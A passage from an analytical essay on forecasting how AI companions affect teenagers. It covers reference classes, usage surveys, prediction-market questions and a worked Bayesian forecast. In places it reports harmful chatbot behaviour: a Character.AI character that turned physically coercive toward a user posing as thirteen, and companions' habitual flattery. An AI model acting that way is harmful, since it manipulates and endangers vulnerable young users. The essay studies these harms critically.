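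Companion providers hold richer data, because the conversation is the product. Suppose a company gives a new version of its companion to a million randomly chosen users and keeps another million on the old one. If 0.15% of users on the old version and 0.18% on the new one show signs of crisis in a week, the counts are 1,500 and 1,800. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, so the company could spot the problem within a week. In a survey with 10,000 people in each group, the counts would be about 15 and 18, a gap that chance could easily produce.

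A rise like that could also mean the new version makes people more willing to talk about a crisis they were already in, which might be a good thing. The company would have to follow up with some of them to find out. Logs also don't cover people who don't use the product, so the company can't use them to measure effects on classmates or to learn how users would have fared without a companion.

Teenagers' conversations with companions include things they have told nobody else, so giving outsiders whole conversations would seriously invade their privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose secure "clean rooms", like those used for US census data, where approved researchers can run an analysis without taking away a copy of the data. An independent board, rather than the company, would decide who gets access. For many questions about companions, researchers would need only the weekly counts.

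The harder problem is that companies have an incentive not to study harm, because their studies may leak or be used as evidence against them. Platformer praised OpenAI for publishing its research and noted that Meta did far less of this kind of work after the Haugen leak. Bak-Coleman and colleagues concede that forcing firms to release internal research could lead them to do less of it. As a fallback, they propose requiring companies to disclose at least which experiments they have run. Regulators of AI companions could go further and make a few measurements compulsory, so that a company gains nothing by not looking for harm. California's law on companion chatbots takes a small step in this direction by requiring yearly reports on crisis referrals from July 2027.

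## Which past technologies AI companions resemble

There is little direct evidence about AI companions, so forecasters have to start from how similar products turned out. Social media is the most popular comparison, but there are also reasonable arguments for comic books, cigarettes, therapy apps and television characters.

### How reference-class forecasting works

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped to write a new school curriculum in Israel. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) recounts that the team's guesses of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He replied that about 40% had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

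The expert had known about those other teams all along, but he hadn't used them in his own guess. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, argue that people nearly always rely on what they know about the case in front of them and neglect how similar cases turned out. They propose a correction in five steps, which they illustrate with a publisher who wants to forecast the sales of a book:

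1. Choose a reference class, such as other books of the same type.
2. Find out how the class has done. Suppose its books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what is special about this book, say 12,000 copies.
4. Judge how well such intuitions predict sales. If the publisher could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, the correlation is roughly 0.6 (2 × 0.8 − 1).
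5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average. The forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

If the publisher's intuitions were worthless, the correlation would be zero and the best forecast for every book would be 4,000.

Kahneman and Tversky had not systematically tested this procedure when they published it. Flyvbjerg later applied it to transport projects, where planners had underestimated the cost of railways by an average of 45%. He writes that a reference class should be broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. He also concedes that a good class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, a difficulty forecasters face with AI companions.

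### One product, many classes

Any case belongs to many classes. The publisher could compare a novel about a shipwreck with the author's other books, with other sea stories or with hardback novels, and each class has a different average. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek's paper *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) argues that part of the problem disappears once we accept that every probability is relative to some condition. A man can have one chance of reaching 80 as a smoker and another as a marathon runner, without contradiction. But Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which probability the man should use when he buys a pension.

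The choice of reference class matters most when intuition is a poor guide, as it probably is for AI companions. Suppose a forecaster reads about the lawsuits and guesses that companions make users 0.30 standard deviations more depressed, and that such guesses correlate at only 0.2 with the truth. If her reference class is technologies that had no effect on average, step 5 gives a forecast of 0.06 worse. If it is social media, with an average harm of 0.06 (the result of the largest Facebook trial), the forecast is 0.11 worse. If it is mental health apps, and they improve depression by an average of 0.20, the forecast is 0.10 *better*. I invented most of these inputs, but they show that the same guess can lead to forecasts with opposite signs, depending on the reference class.

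Lawyers also disagree about whether the law should treat AI companions as consumer products, online platforms, medical tools or something like a relationship, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions* (2026).

When past cases are hard to compare, Kahneman and Tversky suggest forecasting a different quantity as a partial solution. Two new products may have unrelated development costs, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets may still be comparable. A forecaster could likewise ask how much the first estimates of a technology's effects usually shrink when larger studies arrive. For quitting social media, the pooled estimate from small trials was 0.25 standard deviations, and the largest trial found an effect about a quarter of that size for quitting Facebook. Some of the gap comes from differences in trial design, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

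The table shows what a forecaster would expect from each of five classes.

| Reference class | Likely direction | Likely size | Time to good evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier media alarms | Neutral | Near zero on average | Decades, or never | Leaves out alarms that proved right |
| Social media | Some harm | Small on average, disputed for whole generations | More than 15 years so far | Its own effects are in dispute |
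| Tobacco and gambling | Harm | Large for heavy users | Decades for tobacco | Harm is easier to identify |
| Digital mental health tools | Benefit | Small to moderate | Months | Users are seeking treatment |
| Attachment to media figures | Mostly harmless | Small | Unclear | The figures can't reply |

### Radio, comics, television and video games

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared them to alcoholics. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940, so parents had little experience with them. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, uses this and later examples to describe a cycle with four stages. The public becomes worried about a technology, and politicians promise to act but hand the question to scientists.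 The scientists start almost from scratch, because no theory carries over from the previous technology. Before they have an answer, a newer technology arrives and the public worries about that instead.

Comic books were the subject of a similar dispute in the 1950s. The psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed them for children's maladjustment and helped to bring about restrictive laws, but aggression among adolescents remained a major problem. *A History of Panic Over Entertainment Technology* (Ferguson, 2018) describes a later million-dollar American inquiry into television violence. Its organisers copied the committee that had examined tobacco and hoped to settle the question in the same way. After 23 studies, the inquiry concluded, roughly, that the effect depends on the child.

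A forecaster who puts AI companions in this class will expect the alarm to fade and the average effect to be close to zero. The first expectation is much safer. Orben writes that evidence didn't calm people's fears in any of these cases, and that society simply moved on. Others have turned her cycle into a stronger claim. Pessimists Archive's *Too Much Too Much* cites it as if each panic had ended with the discovery that the technology was harmless, and Techdirt's *Free Speech Experts* asserts that the evidence eventually makes every panic look ridiculous. Violent video games come closest to fitting that account. Ferguson's article in Behavioral Scientist reports that in 2017 a division of the American Psychological Association warned journalists not to link the games to violence in society. But he thinks the uproar also died down because gamers were reaching middle age.

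That second explanation has some support. *What I didn’t grow up with is dangerous* reports that people are less likely to think a technology corrupts the young if they have personal experience of it. If so, worry about AI companions will probably fade when today's teenagers become parents, even if companions harmed them.

People also remember alarms selectively. In *Moral Panic?*, the columnist John Stossel quotes Ferguson on past attempts to restrict pinball, comics and rock music, and Haidt on age limits for alcohol. Each has picked a precedent that suits him. When an alarm turns out to be right, as the one about leaded petrol did, people stop calling it a panic and leave it out of lists of past panics. Suppose 5 of 20 alarms about products and children were justified. If historians of panics write only about the other 15, a reader will conclude that such alarms are never right, when 25%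 were. To estimate that rate, someone would have to list the alarms from old newspapers before checking how each turned out.

Even a list like that might not reveal much about the kind of harm to expect. American Heritage reports that early critics of television predicted it would produce a generation of conformists. Some years later, critics blamed it for unrest and rebellion.

### Cigarettes, betting, therapy apps and television characters

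Tobacco shows that some alarms prove justified, and that evidence of harm can take decades to appear. When Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published their first study linking smoking to lung cancer in 1950, British men had been smoking cigarettes in large numbers for more than thirty years. Lung cancer is rare among people who have never smoked, which made their task easier in one respect. Plenty of teenagers without an AI companion are lonely, so an equally serious harm from companions could be harder to prove.

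Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, links AI companions to smoking through loneliness. She cites the US Surgeon General's comparison between lacking social connection and smoking fifteen cigarettes a day, and argues that companions make loneliness worse. But that comparison is for a serious lack of human contact, and a companion that made a girl 0.05 standard deviations lonelier would not do nearly that much harm.

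Gambling is probably a better model for harm that falls on a minority. Newport writes in *What's Worrying Jonathan Haidt Now?* that online betting companies remove customers who win consistently, which leaves the ones who lose money. A parent or researcher can add up those losses from bank statements, but there is no such record when a boy stops calling his friends because of a chatbot.

Digital mental health tools, such as apps that teach exercises for anxiety, point in the opposite direction. Researchers can test them in a few weeks and usually find a modest average improvement. But people download such an app to get better and should need it less if it works, whereas a companion company wants its customers to stay. McLean adds in *First We Gave AI Our Tasks. Now We're Giving It Our Hearts* that licensed clinicians don't design most chatbots and that no clinical standards apply to them.

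Comparing AI companions with approved medicines would flatter them even more. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025) says that American drugs take about nine years to reach the market and medical devices about seven, because companies must first show that they are safe and effective. The products on sale are therefore the ones that passed. Companions went on sale without any such test, so the fair comparison is with all drugs that enter human trials, most of which never reach patients.

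The last comparison is with the attachment that viewers form to television characters and celebrities, which psychologists call a parasocial relationship. Millions of people have felt close to someone on a screen and come to no harm. Sewell, the fourteen-year-old in the Florida lawsuit, talked to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, so the two kinds of attachment can overlap. But the television character spoke the same lines to everyone, whereas the chatbot answered him at once and remembered what he had told it. The comparison also fits badly for users who don't think of the chatbot as a character. McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, writes that most teenagers who have used an AI companion turn to ChatGPT, and treat it as a confidant rather than a romantic partner. For them, a diary that writes back may be a closer comparison.

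### Social media and AI companions, feature by feature

None of these comparisons fits completely, so the table breaks the most popular one into parts. It lists eight features of social media that could affect wellbeing and shows whether the same mechanism exists in AI companions.

| Feature | Social media | AI companions | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | Mostly advertising | Subscriptions, with advertising growing | Partly |
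| Time displaced | Can replace sleep and time with friends | Can do the same | Yes |
| Social comparison | Constant view of classmates' lives | No classmates in a private chat | Mostly no |
| Peer abuse | Bullying and blackmail by other users | The chatbot itself can be abusive | No, but there is a new version |
| Personal tailoring | Software chooses from other people's posts | Software writes each reply for one user | Yes, more strongly |
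| Agreement with the user | Classmates may approve or mock | Frequent flattery | Mostly new |
| Dependence on friends joining | Strong | Weak | Mostly no |
| Provider's control over what is said | Limited, since users write the posts | High, since the provider's model writes the replies | No |

AI companion companies could still come to rely on either subscriptions or advertising. McLean describes companion apps that are free at first and then charge for faster replies and longer memory. A subscriber who chats for six hours a day pays no more than one who chats for twenty minutes and costs more to serve, though the company wants both to keep paying. With advertising, companies would earn more from longer use, and Bernstein reports that they are increasingly turning to it. If they succeed, the comparison with social media will become stronger.

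AI companions, like social media, can displace time with friends, but young people now have less of that time to lose. According to Bernstein, Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 and 35 minutes in 2024. AI companions can't have caused most of that fall, because few people had one before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. A teenager who takes up a companion today may give up time on TikTok rather than with friends, in which case the effect depends on whether the companion is better or worse for them than TikTok.

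Babwah Brennen (2025), in *Synthetic Images, Real Feelings*, goes through the mechanisms that researchers have proposed for social media and asks how AI tools on those platforms would affect each one. He expects edited pictures to worsen social comparison and chatbots to offer some people support, though poor support in some cases. This is more useful than asking whether AI as a whole is like social media. In a private chat, there is nobody prettier or more popular to look at. But a girl might start comparing her friends with a companion that never gets bored of her. McLean cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media in which nearly a third of American teenagers said that talking to an AI was at least as satisfying as talking to a person, including 10% who found it more satisfying. (Issues in Science and Technology's *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen’s Friend* turns this into 31% who find it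 more enjoyable, which seems to be a misreading.)

On Instagram, abusive messages come from other users, but on an AI companion app the company's own system can write them. In 2025, McLean opened a Character.AI account posing as a thirteen-year-old and could still talk to a character that had become physically coercive when she tried to leave an earlier chat.

A provider can therefore fix some problems much faster than a social media company can. Chinese regulators issued rules on humanlike AI in April 2026, and these took effect on 15 July, according to Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*. Just Security reports that the country's three leading AI companies responded by removing custom personas first and leaving their general assistants alone. No social media platform could remove bullying from its users' posts that way. The provider's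 control over its product also means that one bad decision can reach every user at once.

Evidence from social media is least useful for forecasting the effects of AI companions' flattery. Bernstein argues that teenagers learn social skills partly from disagreement and embarrassment, which a chatbot that always approves of them takes away. Likes are flattering too, but classmates can withhold them. Trials of quitting Instagram therefore reveal almost nothing about the effects of years of easy approval, which could be much larger or smaller than any effect those trials found.

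### The arguments over the analogy

Bernstein, a law professor, makes the fullest case for treating AI companions like social media. In *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media*, she argues that social media and AI companion companies both profit from keeping adolescents engaged and use manipulative design to do it. She also thinks a new technology is easy to change only for a short period, before businesses and families come to depend on it, and that this period has passed for social media but not yet for companions. Brookings makes a shorter version of the argument and warns that companions may be the greater risk.

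Wu (2026), in *Governing AI Companionship*, thinks regulators can learn from social media about harmful content and addictive design, but will need new ideas for the social power that companion companies may accumulate and for the effects on society as companions spread.

These arguments give more reason to think that similar laws could work than that the effects will be similar. Shops check customers' ages for both beer and lottery tickets, but nobody would use the health effects of one to predict those of the other. Bernstein also relies on evidence that social media has harmed children, while acknowledging that scientists are still debating it. Someone who doubts that evidence has little reason to accept the analogy.

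Masiello (2025), in *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, thinks AI companions could be much easier to study than social media. Researchers building an experimental social network have to persuade participants' friends to join, but they can give a participant an experimental chatbot straight away. She also argues that researchers need only the participant's consent to study their chats, because the chats don't contain other users' accounts and posts. Masiello's firm works for several AI companies that run chatbots, so she has an interest in the outcome. She is also a former executive of the e-cigarette company Juul.

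The timing so far supports her. The largest trial of quitting Facebook took place 16 years after Facebook opened, while the French trial of more than 12,000 adults appeared less than four years after ChatGPT. But she exaggerates the difference in privacy. A girl who asks a chatbot how to help a friend with an eating disorder puts her friend's secret in the chat log without the friend's consent. Faster trials of individual users also won't show how their classmates are affected. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) predicts that people's social networks will include both humans and AI systems, influencing one another in complicated ways.

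### A range instead of a base rate

Even a forecaster who fully accepts the analogy can't take a single number from it. For individual users, estimates of how much quitting social media helps range from almost nothing to 0.25 standard deviations or more, and researchers still disagree about whether social media caused much of the decline in wellbeing across a generation. Taking the midpoint between the two sides and treating it as a known average discards the most important information, which is how uncertain that average is.

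Social media is also a single technology, and a reference class needs several cases. Treating each platform as a case helps a little. In the Dutch diary study, participants were less happy when they used TikTok more than usual, but this wasn't true of WhatsApp or Snapchat. AI companions resemble WhatsApp in that people use them to chat, and TikTok in that software tailors what people see. It isn't clear which resemblance should count for more.

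Kahneman and Tversky's rule is that the forecast range for one case should be √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the range for its class, where *r* is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8%, and a correlation of 0.2 narrows it by 2%. So a forecaster who has read every study of AI companions, but whose predictions are not much better than chance, should still give a range nearly as wide as the one for social media. Most people would find that hard to accept. Kahneman and Tversky report that people who give ranges they are 98% sure contain the answer are typically wrong more than a quarter of the time.

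### Products that change during the study

The social media of 2010 is itself only a past technology that resembles today's. Even if researchers in 2010 had settled what Facebook did to its users, their answer would have been a poor guide to teenagers in 2026, many of whom watch short videos by strangers that an algorithm has picked for them.

AI companions are changing faster than social media. The Canadian trial that compared a chatbot with a fellow student used a model that is already outdated, and Character.AI no longer offers teenagers the open-ended chats that made it famous. The two technologies are also merging, since Snapchat and Meta have put chatbots in their apps. A study of "social media" in 2030 may include a good deal of AI companionship, whether or not its designers intend it.

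Orben recommends that researchers study the particular uses that set a technology apart, and state whom they studied, how long after use they measured the effect, and how large it was. For example, a trial could randomly assign teenagers to a companion that flatters them or one that is friendly but willing to disagree. This would measure the effect of flattery, so the result could still be useful after the model was no longer available. A trial of "using Replika" would be harder to apply once Replika had changed.

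## Forecasts of AI companion use and its effects

How much AI companions change a generation will depend partly on how many people use them. The most detailed forecast of their use comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute set up in 2025 to survey AI experts every month. The panel's 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. The institute also asks the same questions of members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests.

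### From 6% of adults to 30%

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports what share of US adults its panel expected to "self-report using AI for companionship at least once daily". The panellists knew that a July 2025 poll had put the figure at 6%. Each gave a middle estimate and a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer.

| By the end of | Median expert's forecast | Middle half of experts' forecasts | Typical expert's own 50% range |
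|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 8% to 15% | 7% to 15% |
| 2030 | 15% | 11% to 25% | 10% to 25% |
| 2040 | 30% | 16% to 40% | 15% to 45% |

The experts' forecasts differed from one another by about as much as each expert was uncertain about their own. One in ten experts expected more than 60% of adults to be daily users by 2040. Superforecasters gave similar answers, but the median member of the public expected only 20%. The experts' medians imply that use will grow by about 18% a year until the end of 2030 and then about 7% a year.

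Panellists who gave high forecasts often mentioned loneliness, better AI, and devices that put a chatbot within reach all day. One based a forecast on Facebook, which about half of American adults used daily by 2021. Facebook is a doubtful guide to how fast companions will spread, since people joined it because their friends were there, and a companion is just as useful to someone whose friends don't have one. A panellist with a low forecast thought use would level off at around a quarter of adults, the share who go to therapy. That ceiling is probably too low, because therapy is expensive and many chatbots are free.

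A better reason for doubt is that nobody knows why young adults use companions more than older adults do. If it is because they grew up with chatbots, they will keep using them, and overall use will rise as they age. If it is because people in their early twenties are often single and have just moved to a new city, many will stop.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the panel returned in June 2026 to one of its original questions, about AI's overall impact on society. The institute doesn't appear to have updated the companionship forecast.

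### How many people use AI companions now?

The 6% figure comes from a survey of 1,437 adults by AP-NORC (2025), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. AP-NORC didn't define companionship, so respondents decided what counted. The survey's margin of error is 3.6 percentage points for results near 50%, but about 1.7 points for a result of 6%, so the baseline could easily be anywhere from 4% to 8%.

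LEAP will settle its question with a broader definition than AP-NORC's, accepting polls about daily use for "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships". A woman who asks ChatGPT every evening how to handle her boss might answer no to AP-NORC's question but yes to one with the broader definition. So the measured share could rise even if nobody uses AI differently.

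Pew Research Center's results show how much a question's wording matters. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and asked chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots for companionship, or for emotional support or advice. Of all adults, 4% said yes to the first and 10% to the second.

Pew's 4% is for people who *ever* use chatbots for companionship, yet it is lower than AP-NORC's figure for people who use AI that way every day. The two polls therefore can't both have measured the same thing accurately. Chance may explain some of the gap, and so may differences in the questions. AP-NORC asked about AI in general, while Pew asked only about chatbots. Pew also listed emotional support separately, so some people who would have said yes to AP-NORC may have chosen only that option.

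Elon University's May 2026 survey produced a much larger number. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) classifies 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", meaning that they had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. These included companionship when lonely, romantic chat and advice on personal matters, but also amusement. Shimabukuro (2026) objects that asking ChatGPT for a limerick about your cat isn't companionship, and that Elon's report doesn't give the number of people who qualified through amusement alone.

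Of the 27% in Elon's survey, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters, which is about 10% of adult internet users. The share with at least one purpose other than amusement is therefore between 10% and 27%. Twenty percent of the same group had used AI for company when they felt lonely, which is about 5% of adult internet users. These two results are close to Pew's 10% for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, so the surveys' headline figures differ mostly because they count different things.

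The best-known figure for teenagers comes from a Common Sense Media survey in spring 2025, in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had used an AI companion at least once. The survey described companions as digital friends or characters that people can text or talk with. Pew's figures are far lower. Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reports that 16% of teenagers use AI for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

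| Survey | People and date | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | US adults, July 2025 | AI for companionship, undefined | 16% ever, 6% daily |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Any of seven uses in six months | 27% |
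| Common Sense Media | US teenagers, spring 2025 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
| Pew, reported by Silberling | US teenagers, published February 2026 | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |

A teenager who once spent ten minutes role-playing on Character.AI counts toward Common Sense Media's 72% but not Pew's 12%. The choice of figure matters when a forecaster uses an effect on users to estimate the average effect on all teenagers. Suppose companions make teenagers who confide in them 0.10 standard deviations more depressed. If 12% of teenagers confide in one, average depression across all teenagers rises by 0.012 standard deviations. Applying the same effect to the 72% would give 0.072, which is six times too high.

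Small changes in wording affect the results even within one survey. In Elon's group of companion users, 20% had used AI for companionship when lonely, 23% had used it when "feeling lonely or depressed", and 38% agreed that they sometimes chat with AI "just to feel less alone". A company or campaigner could therefore pick a low or high figure from the same 1,000 people to suit their case.

### Richer, healthier and no happier

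Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the LEAP panel also forecast wellbeing, measured by the worldwide average on the Gallup World Poll's life-rating ladder, which runs from 0 to 10. The average was 5.44 in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that most median forecasts for 2040 were only about 5.5 to 5.6, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. No group's median was above 6.1 in any scenario.

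The same experts expect large gains elsewhere if AI progresses rapidly. They think it would raise American life expectancy to 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow, and lift economic growth in rich countries to 5% a year by 2050. They also think the average American chatbot user in 2030 would want $1,500 to give up AI for a month.

The forecasters expected little change in life satisfaction mainly because the average had barely moved in more than a decade, despite the pandemic and a period of high inflation. Some also thought that the wealth from AI would not be widely shared, or that AI would cause a "crisis in human purpose".

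A forecaster can consistently expect people to pay a lot for AI and be no happier for having it. Many of the students who wanted $55 to quit TikTok on their own would have preferred a world without it. But the forecast is very weak evidence about teenagers and AI companions. The world average was also flat while the share of American high school students with persistent sadness rose by ten percentage points. If all 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17 dropped a full point on the ladder, the world average would fall by less than 0.01, so a forecaster could predict it exactly and still miss another decline in teenage wellbeing as large as the last one.

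In another poll from May 2026, 69% of American adults thought AI would weaken the bonds between people, including 33% who thought it would do so "a lot" (Rainie and Anderson, *Human Purpose in Peril*, 2026). According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI experts and the American public disagree about nearly every aspect of AI's future, but both expect it to hurt personal relationships.

Only 15% of the chatbot users surveyed by Gottfried and colleagues said chatbots had hurt their relationships, while 13% said chatbots had helped and 72% said they had done neither. Users may be right about their own relationships and too pessimistic about other people's. They may also miss some of the harm, for example when a friend stops calling because the friend now asks ChatGPT. People's guesses about what has affected them are weak evidence either way, as the argument over Meta's surveys of teenage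 girls showed.

### Questions that teach forecasters nothing

A badly worded forecasting question can waste everyone's effort. *What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI* (MaxR, 2021), posted on the forecasting site Metaculus in May 2021, asked how many customers the most popular romantic companion would have before 2025. The combined forecast from 83 people was 5.84 million customers. The question resolved as "ambiguous" in February 2025, so nobody found out how accurate the forecast was.

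The wording is open to dispute. A "customer" could be anyone with an account, anyone who logged in that month, or only those who pay. It is also unclear which products count as romantic. Character.AI reportedly had 20 million monthly users, but outsiders can't tell how many used it for romance. Even a precise definition won't help if the company is the only source for a number and has no reason to publish it.

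On another Metaculus question, the median forecast for when most Americans will personally know someone who has dated an AI is October 2032. In Elon's survey, 9% of companion users, or about 2.4% of adult internet users, had used AI for romantic chat. Someone who knows 100 randomly chosen adult internet users would have a roughly 90% chance of knowing at least one who had done so. So most Americans may already know such a person, if romantic chat counts as dating. But if they also have to know that the person has done it, the event may be decades away, because few people would mention it at work.

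A question can also have the opposite problem, where its answer is clear but carries no information. *Will there be at least one peer-reviewed study correlating AI usage*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, is about whether research will link chatbots to mental illness by the end of 2028. A single study would be enough if it found any statistically significant positive association between chatbot use and symptoms of a condition such as depression or anxiety, even if the only reason was that depressed people had turned to chatbots. Bettors put the chance at 91%, which looks too low because the question's examples include two studies from 2025 that seem to qualify.

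The market would probably resolve "yes" even if chatbots had no connection with mental health. If researchers ran 100 independent tests of a harmless product, each with a 2.5% chance of wrongly pointing to harm, the chance of at least one such result would be 92%. Reverse causation makes a "yes" even more likely because, as one trader points out, people who are going through a divorce or have lost their job will probably talk to chatbots more.

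One way to judge a forecasting question is by how much its answer would change a forecaster's estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that chatbots make people more depressed, and that a qualifying study is 99.9% likely to appear if they do and 98% likely if they don't. A "yes" should then raise her estimate to only 30.4%. A "no" would be very informative, but it is extremely unlikely.

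A more careful Manifold question, *Daily LLM assistant personal usage exceeds 2 hours for >10% of users*, sets a threshold (at least 10% of a chatbot's daily users spending two hours or more a day), a minimum period of a month, and a list of acceptable sources. But it counts only time on tasks unrelated to work. Firms that track app use can see how long an app is open but usually not what the person is doing in it. Traders may therefore be betting mostly on whether an AI company will publish the figure.

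### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict the average effect of AI companions on depression after a year among American teenagers who use them, compared with similar teenagers who have no access. She measures the effect in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean harm. All the inputs below are invented, though the first is close to what the largest Facebook trial found.

She starts with social media and takes an average effect of −0.05. Companions differ from social media in many ways, so she uses a wide spread of 0.15, which puts about a two in three chance on the true effect being between −0.20 and +0.10. At this stage she gives a 37% chance to harm greater than 0.1.

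Then she reads a trial of companions with an estimate of −0.03 and a standard error of 0.10. The standard error measures how far chance is likely to have moved the estimate, and 0.10 is about what you would expect from a trial with 200 people in each group.

To combine the two estimates, she weights each by one divided by its spread squared, so the more precise one counts for more. The weights are about 44 for social media (1/0.15²) and 100 for the trial (1/0.10²), or 31% and 69% of the total. The combined estimate is (0.69 × −0.03) + (0.31 × −0.05), or about −0.04. Its spread is one divided by the square root of the total weight, 144, or about 0.08, which is smaller than either original spread.

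If her uncertainty follows a bell curve, there is a 22% chance that the average harm is greater than 0.1 standard deviations. The table shows how the result changes with different inputs.

| Inputs | Combined estimate | Spread | Chance of any average harm | Chance of harm beyond 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media as a loose guide (spread 0.15) | −0.04 | 0.08 | 67% | 22% |
| Social media as a close match (spread 0.05) | −0.05 | 0.04 | 85% | 11% |
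| Loose guide, and the trial may be biased by about 0.10 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 65% | 28% |
| Loose guide, with a real trial of quitting AI assistants | −0.07 | 0.11 | 75% | 40% |

Treating social media as a close match for AI companions raises the estimated chance of some harm but halves the estimated chance of serious harm. People who say that companions are "social media all over again" usually mean it as a warning, but those who accept that social media's average effect is around −0.05 should worry less about a large average effect than people who think companions are something new.

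The last row reverses the result of the quitting trial by Zhao and colleagues and assumes that using AI assistants makes people 0.10 lonelier, with a standard error of about 0.05. Because the trial didn't study companions, the row includes the same 0.15 allowance for dissimilarity as the social media figure. Without that allowance, the chance of harm beyond 0.1 would be 46%. A single study can still double the forecast, so these percentages will probably be out of date quickly. They also depend on treating loneliness as a stand-in for depression, which the trial gives little reason to do, since it found no significant effect on mood.

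The method leaves out several things that could matter more than its inputs. It predicts only the average effect on users, so it misses serious harm to a few of them and any effect on their classmates. It also assumes that teenagers in 2030 will use companions like the one in the trial.

The bell curve is another assumption, and it makes extreme outcomes very unlikely. With the inputs in the first row, the chance of harm beyond 0.3 standard deviations is less than one in a thousand. Nobody knows enough about companions to be that confident. A forecaster could allow for this by assigning, say, a 5% chance that her whole model is wrong and the effect could be almost anything.

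She also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If she chose −0.05 partly because she had read the companion trial, the trial's result affects both inputs and the final spread is too narrow.

### Three questions for 2030

Better questions would let forecasters check some of this. Each of these names a population, a measure, a comparison and a source.

1. **Will Pew Research Center report by the end of 2028 that at least 25% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots for emotional support or advice?** The comparison is the 12% that Pew published in February 2026. The wording has to stay the same, and if Pew changes it or doesn't repeat the survey, the question is void. The answer would show how fast this use is spreading, but not whether it does any harm.

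2. **Will the largest qualifying trial published by 30 June 2030 estimate that companion features make teenagers at least 0.10 standard deviations more depressed?** To qualify, a trial must randomly assign at least 2,000 people aged 13 to 17 to the same chatbot with or without companion features for three months or more. The measure is the depression questionnaire named in the trial's registered plan, and the source is the published paper. Only the estimate counts, whether or not it is statistically significant. With the inputs in the first row of the table, the chance is about 25% for a trial of 2,000. That is slightly higher than 22% because chance will move the trial's own estimate too. There may be no such trial by then, in which case the question is void, so forecasters should also predict whether anyone will run one.

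3. **Will at least 17% of Americans aged 12 to 17 have had a major depressive episode in the past year, according to SAMHSA's survey for 2028?** The comparison is 15.1% in 2025, and SAMHSA should publish the result in 2029. A question about a rate can't isolate the effect of companions, but forecasters could answer it twice, once assuming that the answer to the first question is yes and once assuming that it is no. If they gave 35% and 30%, the gap would show that they expect depression and chatbot use to rise together. It wouldn't show that they blame chatbots, because more depressed teenagers might also mean more teenagers looking for support.

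## How much evidence to require before acting

If a forecaster puts the chance of serious harm from AI companions at 22%, a government still has to decide whether that is high enough to act on. Official bodies have already faced this kind of decision over social media, and they gave conflicting advice.

### Three American reports

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared what three American bodies published on social media and adolescent health in 2023 and 2024.

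| Body | Length | Main conclusion | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Surgeon General | 25 pages | Too little evidence that social media is "sufficiently safe" for young people | Limit access and strengthen minimum ages |
| American Psychological Association (APA) | 6 and 11 pages | Social media is not inherently good or bad for young people | Safer design, industry standards and parental monitoring |
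| National Academies | 287 pages | The research doesn't show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level | Be cautious about measures aimed at the whole population |

Between them, the three bodies cited 617 distinct journal articles. Only four appeared in all three reports, an overlap of less than 1%, and another 20 appeared in two. The percentage is low partly because the lists differ so much in length. The Surgeon General cited just 64 journal articles and the National Academies 527, so the overlap couldn't have exceeded about 12% even if the shorter lists had come entirely from the longest one. Still, four out of a possible 64 is very few.

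The bodies relied on similar kinds of studies, so a preference for experiments over surveys doesn't explain the conflicting advice. Of the 355 articles mainly about social media's effects, only 17% used methods that could plausibly show cause and effect.

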